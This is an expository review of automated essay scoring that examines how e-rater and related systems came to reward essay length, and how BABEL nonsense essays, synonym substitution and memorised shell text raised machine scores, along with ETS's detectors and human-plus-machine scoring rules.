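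Some 2026 models combine counted features with neural representations of the text. In *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment*, Hua (2026) used three versions of GPT-5 to summarize essays from ASAP 2.0 and converted the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning. The scoring model combined these with 22 features of the original essays, including four connective counts, three readability indices and two error measures. Kappa ranged from 0.833 to 0.844, depending on the version of GPT-5.

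Hua did not remove any feature group, so these results don't show what the connectives, readability indices or errors contributed. The counted features may have mattered partly because they recorded essay length. Top-scoring essays averaged 766 tokens (words or parts of words), but no summary could exceed 512.

In other examinations, error counts are part of the rubric. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) scored 1,545 trial-exam essays in Estonian with language models and with statistical models of text features, and found that automated scoring could perform about as well as human raters. Spelling, punctuation and formatting account for 9 of the 27 points in the exam's rubric, and raters judge spelling by the number of errors. But raters are not supposed to count the same type of mistake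 twice, so a program that counts every misspelled word would not follow the rubric.

### Why the ASAP correlations are higher

The total number of conjunctions in an essay correlated with its score at up to 0.50 in ASAP, while McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy found no significant correlation for any connective index. The main reason is probably that their indices measure rates rather than totals.

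Tate and colleagues' data allow an estimate of the size of this effect. They analysed 1,067 essays by students in grades 7 to 12 in one US school district, 174 of which had human scores. Students had limited time to interpret a newspaper article. Word count correlated 0.64 with the score. Coh-Metrix measured three kinds of connectives per 1,000 words. The paper also gives the correlations between these rates and word count, so one can calculate the partial correlations that are missing for ASAP.

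One can also estimate how strongly the total number of connectives would correlate with the score. A total is the rate multiplied by the length, so to a first approximation

correlation of the total with the score = (L × s + R × r) / √(L² + R² + 2 × L × R × t)

Here *L* and *R* are the standard deviations of length and rate, each divided by the corresponding mean. *s* and *r* are the correlations of length and rate with the score, and *t* is the correlation between length and rate. For logical connectives such as "and", *L* is 0.56, *R* is 0.52, *s* is 0.64, *r* is 0.04 and *t* is 0.13, so the formula gives about 0.47.

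| Connectives | Rate and score | Rate and score, controlling for length | Total and score (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical (e.g. "and") | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.47 |
| Contrastive (e.g. "although") | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Additive (e.g. "moreover") | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

The estimated connective totals correlate moderately with the scores, close to the ASAP figure for conjunctions. Dividing these totals by essay length leaves almost no correlation.

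Contrastive connectives may be an exception. Essays in the higher-scoring half had 19.9 of them per 1,000 words, compared with 12.7 in the lower half. This difference implies a correlation of about 0.33, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.19 in the paper's correlation table. If 0.33 is right, the partial correlation would be about 0.28. Tate and colleagues found no significant effect of connectives in a statistical model that controlled for length, but the model combined all three kinds into one factor, which could have hidden an effect of the contrastive ones.

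Li and Ng's comparison of ASAP with their own collection also suggests that essay length matters. In ASAP, the number of different words had the highest correlation with scores among 86 features, at 0.69, and the number of sentences reached 0.65. In their learner essays, most of which have similar lengths, no feature's correlation exceeded 0.31. The Coleman–Liau readability index had the highest, followed by measures of word length.

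Age may account for some of the remaining differences between studies. Tate and colleagues cite research in which children become more skilled with connectives until about 8th grade and then rely on them less. Kundu and Barbosa used essays by 7th- and 8th-graders, for whom frequent connectives may still be a sign of progress. College students can use other means, such as the order of their points, to show how their ideas relate.

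A feature's importance may also depend on how much a student has written. McNamara, Crossley and colleagues (2015) designed a model on this assumption in *A hierarchical classification approach to automated essay scoring*. The model first sorted 1,243 essays by their numbers of words and paragraphs, then used different features to score the shorter and longer ones. It matched the human score exactly for 55% of the essays, the same share as Crossley and colleagues' regression for TOEFL. The two studies used different essays, however, so comparing their results doesn't test the assumption.

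Differences between first- and second-language writers are harder to separate from differences between tasks. The TOEFL and FCE writers are all learners of English, but the TOEFL writers argue for a position, while many FCE texts are letters or stories. Researchers can't use ASAP to test whether native language affects the role of connectives, because the corpus doesn't record the writers' native languages.

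## How e-rater combined its features and how far it depended on length

ETS has used e-rater to score real essays since 1999, whereas the models in the Coh-Metrix studies were research tools. On the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, e-rater was the second rater alongside a human. By 2010 it was scoring 5.8 million texts a year, according to ETS figures that Lim and Kahng cite. Its designers deliberately left out any direct measure of essay length, but its scores came to depend heavily on it anyway.

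### Cue words, clauses and vocabulary in the first version

Burstein, Kukich and colleagues (1998), in *Automated Scoring Using A Hybrid Feature Identification Technique*, describe a prototype with 57 features. They chose the features to match the GMAT's scoring guide, which rewards relevance, a well-organised argument, and variety in wording and sentence structure.

The designers left out length for two reasons. In *Enriching Automated Essay Scoring Using Discourse Marking*, Burstein, Kukich and colleagues argue that length is not a criterion for competent writing and that it is easy to coach, because test-takers would soon discover that a certain number of words earns a high score.

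The program first analysed the grammar of each sentence. It then counted the verbs "would", "could", "should", "might" and "may", and four kinds of clause, including subordinate and relative clauses.

E-rater then used a list of cue words to divide the essay into separate points, called arguments, which did not have to match the paragraphs. In one sample essay, a sentence beginning "It is also assumed that" starts a new argument, partly because "also" signals a parallel point. The program labels a later sentence as development of an argument because it contains "such as", which signals detail. Grammatical rules excluded some false matches. Burstein and Chodorow explain in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* that "first" counts as a cue word in "First, it has often been noted" but not in "The first time I went to Europe".

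The third step compared the vocabulary of each argument with that of essays that humans had already scored. Each word in an argument got the weight

(occurrences of the word / occurrences of the most frequent word) × log(training essays / training essays containing the word)

If "engineers" occurs twice in an argument whose most frequent word occurs four times, and 27 of the 270 training essays contain "engineers", its weight is 0.5 × ln(10), or 1.15. A word that occurs in every training essay gets a weight of zero. The program compared these weights, regardless of word order, with those for the training essays at each score level, and gave the argument the score of the most similar level.

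Finally, ETS used stepwise regression to select the features, typically 8 to 12, that best predicted human scores for each essay question. By 1999, ETS was running 75 such models, each with a different combination of features.

The prototype's scores were within one point of a human rater's for 87% to 94% of essays, depending on the question. Two human raters agreed this closely about 90% of the time. However, Burstein and Chodorow calculated that giving every GMAT essay a 4 would achieve about 83% agreement. The argument-by-argument vocabulary score, one of the strongest features, did no better on its own, averaging 82%. Correlations are more informative because a constant score can't correlate with anything. In operational use, e-rater's scores correlated about 0.73 with a single rater's, compared with 0.75 between two raters.

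### How length came back in

The regression used raw counts, which tend to rise with essay length. In the model for one GMAT question, six of the nine features were totals, such as the number of words and phrases that develop an argument. That total also appeared in the models for 14 of the 15 questions in the 1998 study. As with the conjunctions in ASAP, such a total can predict scores simply because it is higher in longer essays.

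The 1999 models often included both the number of verbs such as "would" and "might" and their ratio to all words. Among essays with the same ratio, those with more of these verbs are longer, so a regression that includes both features can give longer essays higher scores without measuring length directly.

The vocabulary score also depended on the number of arguments. The program combined the scores of the separate arguments as follows:

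vocabulary score = (sum of argument scores + number of arguments) / (number of arguments + 1)

If every argument scores 4, an essay with two arguments gets 3.3, one with four gets 4.0 and one with ten gets 4.5, which round to 3, 4 and 5. The designers adjusted for the number of arguments because raters tended to give slightly lower scores to essays with only one or two. This made the program's scores more like the raters', but it also rewarded writers for making more points of the same quality.

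Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, examined e-rater's scores on TOEFL essays. The 1999 version explained little of the variance in human scores beyond what length alone explained. A 2001 version explained significantly more and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary.

A scoring program can agree well with raters and still add little to length. Let *a* be the correlation between machine and human scores, *b* the correlation between machine scores and length, and *c* the correlation between human scores and length. Then

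variance that the machine score adds to length = (a − b × c)² / (1 − b²)

As an invented example, suppose *a* is 0.72, *b* is 0.90 and *c* is 0.70. The machine score alone explains 52% of the variance, but it adds only 4 percentage points to the 49% that length explains. If *b* were 0.70, the machine score would add 10 points.

Overall agreement can also hide differences between groups of writers. In Burstein and Chodorow's study, e-rater was within one point of the human score for 92% and 94% of native Spanish speakers' essays on two questions, but its average scores for these writers were 0.26 and 0.38 points below the human averages. Its averages for Chinese speakers were slightly above the human averages. Chodorow and Burstein later compared Spanish, Arabic and Japanese speakers, and found the same pattern of differences between the groups in human scores and in scores from the 2001 version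 of e-rater, even after controlling for length.

### The ten features of version 2

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a redesigned system with only ten features.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Errors or stylistic faults in relation to essay length |
| Organisation | How many expected parts of a five-paragraph essay are present |
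| Development | Average number of words in each part |
| Vocabulary | How common the essay's words are in general English |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word |
| Closest score level | The score level whose training essays have the most similar vocabulary |
| Similarity to the best essays | How closely the vocabulary matches that of top-scoring essays |

None of these features counts connectives. The style feature covers faults such as repeating a word too often.

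The designers also replaced the separate model for each question with one model for all the questions in a testing program. They objected that the features overlapped so much that the old method could give the same feature a positive weight for one question and a negative weight for another. In version 2, experts could set the weights or limit the ones that a regression produced.

Attali and Burstein say they took great care to make the features relatively independent of length. For the four error features, they divided the number of errors by the number of words. Many essays have no errors of a given kind, so they added 1 to every count before dividing and then took the logarithm:

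error feature = log((errors + 1) / words)

As they acknowledge, this favours longer essays when there are no errors. An error-free essay of 200 words has an adjusted rate of 0.5%, and one of 400 words has 0.25%. The natural logarithms of these rates differ by 0.69. In the TOEFL essays that Lee and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of the usage feature was 0.69 for one question and 0.67 for the other, so doubling the length of an error-free essay would improve this feature by about one standard deviation. The advantage almost disappears when errors are common. The difference between an essay with 9 errors in 200 words and one with 18 in 400 is only 0.05.

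To score organisation, the program labels passages as discourse units, such as a thesis, a main point or a supporting idea. The ideal essay has eight units: an introduction, three main points with a supporting idea for each, and a conclusion. The organisation score is the difference between the number of units in the essay and eight, and main points beyond the third add nothing.

Attali and Burstein print a labelled essay about whether parents should choose their children's careers. It has an introduction with a thesis, two main points, one supporting idea and a conclusion. If the introduction and thesis count as one unit, the essay has five of the eight units, so its organisation score is −3. The development feature is the average length of the units, which is about 31 words if all nine labelled passages in the 282-word essay count. Neither number depends on whether the supporting idea is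 a good reason for the main point.

### Organisation and development together measure length

An essay's length is roughly the number of units multiplied by their average length. In Lee and colleagues' data for one TOEFL question, the average organisation score was −3.4, which corresponds to 4.6 units, and the average unit had 42.5 words. That gives 196 words per essay, close to the actual average of 208. Each feature alone may depend only partly on length, but together they give a model nearly the same information as a word count. Perelman reports that two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, found in 2008 that they could replace both features with word count.

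Organisation and development generally had the highest weights when Attali and Burstein fitted version 2 to human scores. In the model for seventh-grade essays, organisation had 33% of the total weight and development 20%, compared with 2% for grammar. On average across ten testing programs, organisation and development had between a third and a half of the weight.

Development had a large weight even though its correlation with the scores was below 0.4 in every program, probably because it added the information about length that organisation lacked. Among essays with the same number of units, those with longer units are longer overall.

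To score an essay, e-rater expresses each of the ten features in standard deviations from its average and takes their weighted average. It then rescales the result so that its scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's. For example, if a seventh-grader's essay is one standard deviation above average on organisation and development, which have weights of 0.33 and 0.20, and average on everything else, its weighted average is 0.53. If we assume that the weighted averages of all essays have a standard deviation of 0.6, this essay is 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. The human scores averaged 3.22 with a standard deviation of roughly 1.25, so the essay gets about 4.3. It scores a full point above average because it has more and longer parts.

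Lee and colleagues' correlations with human holistic scores show how much other features depended on length.

| Feature | Correlation with score | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the best essays | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Stylistic accuracy | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Vocabulary level | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Closest score level | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Mechanical accuracy | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Grammatical accuracy | 0.39 | 0.20 |
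| Development | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Usage accuracy | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Similarity to the best essays explains 59% of the variance in scores by itself but only 4% of what length leaves unexplained. One likely reason is that a short essay has room for only a few of the topical words that top-scoring essays use. Mechanical accuracy, which includes spelling, keeps more of its predictive power after controlling for length. Fewer errors per word go with higher scores, as expected, unlike the raw error counts in ASAP.

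Development becomes a negative predictor because, among essays of the same length, those with longer units usually have fewer of them. The feature also matched raters' judgments of development poorly, correlating only 0.24 with their separate scores for that quality and −0.15 after controlling for length. Lee and colleagues concluded that e-rater needed a more sophisticated measure of how deeply a writer develops an idea.

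Their list of features for version 2.0 also differs from Attali and Burstein's. It has twelve features, including the total number of words, the kind of direct measure of length that the original designers excluded.

### Agreement with raters as evidence

Attali and Burstein acknowledge that scoring essays by length alone can produce agreement "almost as good as human rates". They call such a system clearly invalid and conclude that agreement on single essays is not enough evidence to support any automated system.

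A machine can agree with one rater more closely than a second rater does, although Attali and Burstein argue that even a perfectly consistent machine never can. If two raters correlate 0.75, then by the correction for unreliability a machine that perfectly predicted the average of many raters would correlate 0.87 with one of them. In their own results, e-rater agreed with a rater at least as closely as another rater did in every program except one of the GMAT tasks.

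As a better test, Attali and Burstein used essays from nearly 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12, who had each written two essays on different questions. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated 0.59, while the average scores of two human raters correlated 0.58. After correction for the unreliability of both measures, e-rater's score on one essay correlated 0.97 with the human score on the other. Attali and Burstein conclude that e-rater and human raters measure virtually the same construct.

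This test removes the random features of a single essay, but it may not expose a reliance on length. Students who write a long essay on one question probably tend to write a long one on the next, so word count could also be consistent and correlate with human scores across essays. Attali and Burstein don't report how well length alone would have done.

A high corrected correlation also doesn't show that two tests measure the same thing. Attali and Burstein cite a 1979 study in which a multiple-choice test of written English had a corrected correlation of 0.90 with students' essays. Students write nothing on a multiple-choice test, so it can't measure whether they can construct an argument.

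### Equal weights and missing qualities

E-rater's dependence on length was partly due to how its designers weighted the features. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, tested a score that gave every feature the same weight. It was as reliable as the usual score but had a significantly lower correlation with essay length. With ten equally weighted features, organisation and development would together have 20% of the weight, well below their share in the fitted models. E-rater could therefore have scored students as consistently while depending less on length. The usual weights favoured length because they came from a regression fitted to human scores, which length predicts well.

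In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest that experts start from the statistically fitted weights and adjust them only somewhat, but warn that the resulting scores may match human ratings less closely. In Attali and Burstein's tests, though, using one fixed set of weights for every program hardly affected agreement with human raters.

The choice of weights also affects some groups of students more than others. Attali and Burstein mention an unpublished analysis in which TOEFL test-takers from Asia had higher organisation scores than other test-takers but lower scores for grammar, usage and mechanics. Giving more weight to organisation would therefore raise their overall scores relative to the others.

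No set of weights can make up for qualities that the features don't measure. Attali and Burstein acknowledge that their features miss some important aspects of writing and measure others imperfectly. Lee and colleagues list sentence variety, depth of development, coherence and appropriate word choice among the missing qualities. Barkaoui and Woodworth add argument quality and whether the content is meaningful. They also cite a 2008 study in which content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variance in scores from Criterion, an ETS writing program that uses e-rater.

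## Essays written to fool e-rater and memorised phrases in real exams

None of e-rater's features measures the quality of an argument, so a writer who knows the features might score well without arguing well. ETS invited people to try this before it used e-rater on the GRE. Perelman, the critic of the SAT essay, later built a program that wrote nonsense essays that scored well. Some candidates in real exams use a milder method and memorise phrases that fit any topic.

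### The 2001 challenge

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked writing experts to write GRE essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for.

The GRE has two writing tasks. In the issue task, candidates take a position on a general statement. In the argument task, they read a short argument and assess its logic. Each writer was asked to write two essays on each of two questions, one aiming for too high a score from e-rater and the other for too low a score. Two trained readers then scored the 63 essays from 1 to 6 without knowing what each writer had intended. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014),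 a collection of ETS studies, summarises the results.

| Agreement | Between the two readers | Between e-rater and a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 52% | 34% |
| Within one point | 92% | 65% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.42 and 0.37 |

On ordinary GMAT essays, e-rater's score had been within one point of a human reader's about nine times in ten. On essays written to fool it, its scores explained at most 18% of the variance in a reader's scores, while one reader's scores explained 67% of the variance in the other's.

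Raising a score was easier than lowering one. E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays meant to score too high, but underrated only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. These counts include half-point differences from the readers' average, which can easily arise by chance. When two readers differ by one point, as they did on about 40% of the essays, their average falls halfway between two whole scores, so a whole-number machine score must miss it by at least half a point. Counting only differences of one point or more, the writers succeeded with 20 of the 30 essays meant to score too high and 6 of the 24 meant to score too low. Three essays scored at least three points too high.

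The largest gaps came from repetition. Some writers copied the same set of paragraphs several times. Others repeated a paragraph but reworded the first sentence, changed a few key words and reordered the remaining sentences.

The formulas for the first version of e-rater may explain why this worked, although the version in the study may have differed. Copying multiplies every raw count, including the number of phrases that develop an argument. It doesn't change the topical word weights, because each weight compares a word with the most frequent word in the same passage. It also increases the number of arguments, which can raise the vocabulary score. An essay with two arguments that each score 4 gets a vocabulary score of 3.3, while three copies of it, with six arguments, get 4.3.

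Writers also used transition phrases to fool e-rater in 2001. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists discourse cues and sophisticated vocabulary among the strategies that worked. Inserting a cue word such as "also" might split one argument into two. By the same formula, that would raise the vocabulary score from 2.5 to 3.3 if both halves still scored 4. But the writers combined several tricks in one essay, and the summary reports no test of the same essay with and without its transitions, so the study doesn't show how many points the transitions added.

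*Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (National Council of Teachers of English, 2013) also describes essays that got a 6 from e-rater for using key phrases from the question, although they merely agreed with the argument they were supposed to analyse. Other essays were underrated, including some with subtle transitions between ideas. A program that looks for "however" will miss a link that a writer makes through the order of two points or a shared example.

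Powers and colleagues presented these failures as a risk of scoring with e-rater alone. ETS responded with flags that send unusual essays to a human, such as those that repeat themselves or share few words with the question. In a later evaluation on GRE essays that human raters had given a zero, the flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays. Only about 1% of all issue essays and 3% of all argument essays needed a second human score because of the flags. However, Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, found that some flags were more consistent than others at identifying essays that e-rater and human raters would score differently. The flags also don't address faulty logic, which had fooled e-rater in 2001 in essays that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

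### BABEL and its nonsense essays

Perelman recalls in *BABEL Generator* that supporters of automated scoring often argued that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. In 2014, he and three undergraduates, including Milo Beckman, tested this claim with a computer program, which was less intelligent than any student. They built the program, the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), in four weeks, meeting once a week.

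BABEL takes one to three keywords from a user and fills sentence patterns with them and with long, rare words. According to Cahill and colleagues, its makers have not described the method in detail, but it is based on the Dada Engine, which produces random text from a grammar. The published excerpts often repeat the same patterns, such as a claim that the topic "has not, and in all likelihood never will be" something. One sentence reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The essays are full of connectives such as "despite the fact that" and "additionally", but the statements they join have no logical relation.

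Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the team based BABEL's design mainly on the published features of e-rater's second version. BABEL normally generated essays of about 500 words, because some scoring programs accepted no more. E-rater accepted up to 1,000, so for longer essays the team generated two texts from the same keywords and randomly mixed their paragraphs.

Perelman submitted 20 pairs of essays to ScoreItNow, a paid practice site where e-rater scored answers to GRE questions. Each pair had one issue essay and one argument essay. One essay exceeded the word limit and Perelman forgot to submit another, which left 19 scores for each task. The scores ranged from 4 to 6 out of 6 and averaged 5.3. The table groups the 38 essays by length.

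| Words | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–896 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 910–946 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 955–998 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Word count correlates at 0.74 with e-rater's score across these essays, the same figure that Kundu and Barbosa found for human scores of the letters about computers. One program wrote all the essays and none of them contains a reason, so neither differences in writers' ability nor better-developed reasons can explain the correlation. Length doesn't explain the whole score, though, because even the 500-word essays got a 4, presumably in large part for their rare words, varied sentences and correct spelling.

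The practice site also returned a comment to Perelman that an essay "articulates a clear and insightful position", which is the rubric's wording for top essays. E-rater did not measure clarity or insight, so the site must have chosen the comment based on the score.

Perelman explains the results by comparing long and rare words to a private library. Someone whose walls are covered with books is probably well read, but a person can also buy books by the shelf to look well read. Long and rare words usually accompany good writing, but a student can memorise them without learning to write well.

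### ETS's detector and Perelman's reply

Cahill and colleagues responded for ETS by generating more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version had new features, including one for coherence that relied partly on transition cues. It gave lower scores on some tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that these were "still much higher than deserved". Scores did not change on the task in which learners of English compare two sources.

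The researchers then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from genuine essays with similar e-rater scores. It used e-rater's own features and made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. This was easy because BABEL used such rare words that its essays' values on the word-rarity feature did not overlap with those of the genuine essays on any task.

E-rater had the same information when it gave the nonsense high scores, but it used it differently. A weighted sum gives a higher score for rarer words, however rare they become, whereas a classifier can learn that no genuine candidate uses so many rare words.

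A detector is useful in an exam only if it does not flag genuine essays, so the researchers ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90, according to the paper's detailed results (the abstract gives 76). Human raters had given 58 of the 90 a zero or marked them unscorable, while 31 had received a score of 1 and one a score of 2. ETS later patented the method in *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2023).

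Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because no candidate can run BABEL during an exam. He expected the detector to miss students who use BABEL's techniques themselves by padding their essays and memorising rare words. Cahill and colleagues largely agree about the detector's scope, writing that students are unlikely to produce text like BABEL's and that essays mixing nonsense with reasonable sentences would be harder to identify. They also doubt that these mixed essays would fool e-rater as successfully as BABEL's do.

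They did test a more general measure of whether an essay's words belong together. It represents each content word as a list of numbers derived from news articles, so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. It then averages the similarity of every pair of words in the essay. For the learners' opinion task, the average was 0.132 for genuine essays and 0.093 for BABEL's, with very little overlap. For the task comparing two sources, the averages were 0.103 and 0.093, with considerable overlap. The measure also ignores word order, so it would not catch a "because" that reverses cause and effect.

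### Replacing common words with rarer ones

Students can memorise a list of impressive synonyms even if they can't run BABEL. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) simulated this with GRE essays in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*. Their program replaced up to 5% of the words, chosen at random, with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of e-rater's scores stayed the same, and only a fraction increased.

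Perelman objects that 5% is very little, only ten words in a 200-word essay. Rounding may also have hidden some of the effect. If e-rater reported whole scores, and the substitutions raised every unrounded score by 0.15 points, only about 15% of the essays would receive a higher reported score, much like the published result. The study is therefore good evidence that a few random substitutions rarely earn a whole point, but it doesn't show what a student could gain by changing more words and choosing them well.

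Automatic substitution also produces odd phrases that a human rater would probably notice. A real essay flagged by Cahill and colleagues' detector refers to the "perusing" section of the test, apparently meaning the reading section. The candidate may have replaced words with synonyms, as Bejar and colleagues did in their simulation, although the essay's many misspellings would have kept its score low anyway.

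### Shell text

Memorising whole sentences takes less skill than choosing synonyms. Shell text is memorised wording that frames an argument and fits any topic. In this invented example, only the words in italics depend on the question:

> There is no denying that this issue has provoked heated debate. Admittedly, those who hold that *cities should ban cars* raise a number of valid concerns. Nevertheless, a closer examination reveals that their reasoning rests on questionable assumptions. In the first place, *many people cannot reach work by bus*.

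The passage has 49 words, of which 38 are shell. It contains three transition phrases and no errors. A candidate could reuse the passage to answer a question about phones in schools by replacing the 11 words in italics.

Good writers also use sentences that organise an argument, so such wording isn't a fault in itself. Madnani, Heilman and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse*, distinguish this organising language from the language that states claims and evidence, and combine rules with a statistical model to find it automatically. But a test candidate may have memorised the organising sentences, in which case they are not evidence that the candidate can organise an argument.

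Students were coached to use connectives before e-rater existed. Perelman quotes a 1983 report on placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of papers that repeated "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern because they saw many papers together. Someone who read only one might have taken the connectives as a sign of organisation, and a program that counts connectives would credit them in every paper.

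In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) studied shell text in real GRE essays. They tested a detection program on more than 200,000 issue and argument essays and compared its results with the judgments of two scoring experts. They then used the program to choose essays for rescoring, to learn whether shell text had affected the original scores.

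The researchers found no evidence that shell text had raised the essays' original scores. Human raters assigned GRE scores at the time, with e-rater as a check, so this suggests that the raters gave candidates little or no credit for shell text. It doesn't show that e-rater would have ignored it too. The new raters gave the essays lower scores than the original raters had, which the researchers call a leniency effect. A lower score on an essay with much shell text could therefore reflect stricter raters instead of the shell text.

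*TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, also cites an ETS study of GRE essays as evidence that human raters treat shell text neutrally, while e-rater may be overrating essays that contain a lot of it. So teachers of exam courses know about the difference, and it gives them a reason to teach templates wherever a machine's score counts.

One reason e-rater might overrate shell text is that the GRE used a general scoring model that leaves out both topical vocabulary features. ETS compared it with models fitted to each question. On the issue task, leaving out topical vocabulary lowered the correlation with human scores only from 0.80 to 0.79, so the simpler model seemed sufficient. But its scoring features don't penalise a paragraph of shell text for being unrelated to the topic. A flag catches the essay only if the whole essay shares very few words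 with the question.

To discourage general memorised answers, ETS also made the questions in the revised GRE more specific, for example by asking about the unstated assumptions of an argument. Separate software looks for essays that closely resemble those of other candidates.

### Gaps between human and e-rater scores by country and group

If memorised text raises e-rater's scores more than human scores, the gap should be largest where candidates memorise most. Burstein and Chodorow found that the first version of e-rater slightly overrated Chinese speakers. Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, in a chapter of Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, compared human and e-rater scores for GRE essays from 2009 and 2010. The table gives some of their results for the issue task. The last column is e-rater's average minus the human average, in standard deviations.

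| Group | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test centres in China | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| Test centres in India | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Test centres in Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Test centres in Japan | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Test centres in Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

Most differences between e-rater's average and the human average were very small. The exception was mainland China, where e-rater's average was 0.45 points higher. An earlier study by Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, in the same collection, found a gap of the same size, with averages of 3.74 for e-rater and 3.29 for human raters.

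Bridgeman and his co-authors suggest that coaching schools in mainland China encourage candidates to memorise large chunks of general, grammatical text. They point out that e-rater overrated candidates from mainland China far more than candidates from Taiwan, who share their language, so the Chinese language is probably not the cause. E-rater also overrated mainland Chinese candidates less on the argument task, where general text is harder to use.

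The comparison with Taiwan also counts against one of Perelman's explanations. He points out that ETS's software detects only about 40% of errors with articles ("a" and "the"), and suggests that this contributes to Mandarin speakers' high scores. But many candidates in Taiwan speak Mandarin too. Korean and Japanese also lack articles, yet e-rater's averages for candidates in Korea and Japan were almost the same as the human averages.

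The comparison between tasks is weaker evidence. When ETS evaluated e-rater before using it on the GRE, it favoured a model with topical vocabulary features for the argument task and one without them for the issue task. If the scores came from models like these, the difference between the models may explain why e-rater overrated memorised text less on the argument task.

Length is the other likely cause. Candidates in mainland China wrote longer issue essays than candidates overall, and had higher e-rater scores for organisation and vocabulary. They also made more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, and their average scores were below the overall average. Five expert raters rescored 90 issue essays from China and 313 argument essays from three groups, all chosen because e-rater and the original rater had disagreed strongly. After this review, the researchers concluded that e-rater gives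 too much weight to length, penalises language errors too lightly and sometimes gives too little weight to content.

The review also suggested that raters apply rules when they weigh an essay's strengths and weaknesses. For example, a rater might decide that an essay whose errors often obscure its meaning can't score above 3, however well organised it is. E-rater instead adds up weighted feature scores, so a strength can offset a weakness. If organisation has a weight of 0.3 and grammar 0.1, an essay one standard deviation above average on organisation and two below on grammar still scores slightly above average on the two combined.

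The effects of memorised text and length on the gap are hard to separate because memorised paragraphs make an essay longer. They also add recognisable parts and rarer words, so they raise the same features as honest effort. The high error rates suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, since text learned from a correct model should contain few errors. Researchers could separate the causes by measuring the shell text in each essay and comparing the gap among essays of equal length with different amounts of it. Neither chapter reports such an analysis. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) present their explanations as hypotheses and consider shortcomings of the human scores as well as e-rater's.

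In Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali's study, e-rater scored African American candidates slightly lower than human raters did, mainly on the argument task, where e-rater's average was about 3.1 and the human average about 3.3. Perelman suggests that e-rater detects nonstandard verb forms well, and so penalises features of African American English more reliably than it penalises missing articles. That could produce the gap, but Perelman cites no test of it on these essays. Memorised text is unlikely to explain a gap in this direction.

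### A machine alone and a machine with a human rater

ETS had considered letting e-rater replace one of the two human raters on the GRE, but the gaps for China and for African American candidates led it to choose a more cautious design. A human and e-rater each scored every essay. If the scores differed by no more than half a point, the human score stood. Otherwise a second human scored the essay, and the candidate received the average of the two human scores. ETS expected about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score.

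Under this rule, a BABEL essay that got a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from a human would go to a second human, who would presumably also give it a 1. E-rater's 6 would not count. Perelman's high scores therefore apply to the practice site and to any test that uses e-rater alone. Similarly, the gap for mainland China mostly led to more second readings and did not directly raise candidates' results.

In an ETS simulation described in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased e-rater as if it had been trained on weaker candidates' essays. The need for extra human scores rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed better than before, probably because more essays received a second human score.

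The protection depends on the rule for combining scores. In 2014, ETS stated that it never averaged human and e-rater scores on the GRE. But in 2020, Perelman quoted an ETS web page saying that the final score was the average of the two if they closely agreed. If "closely" means within half a point, e-rater can move a score by at most a quarter of a point. If it means within one point, a long essay full of shell text could gain up to half a point.

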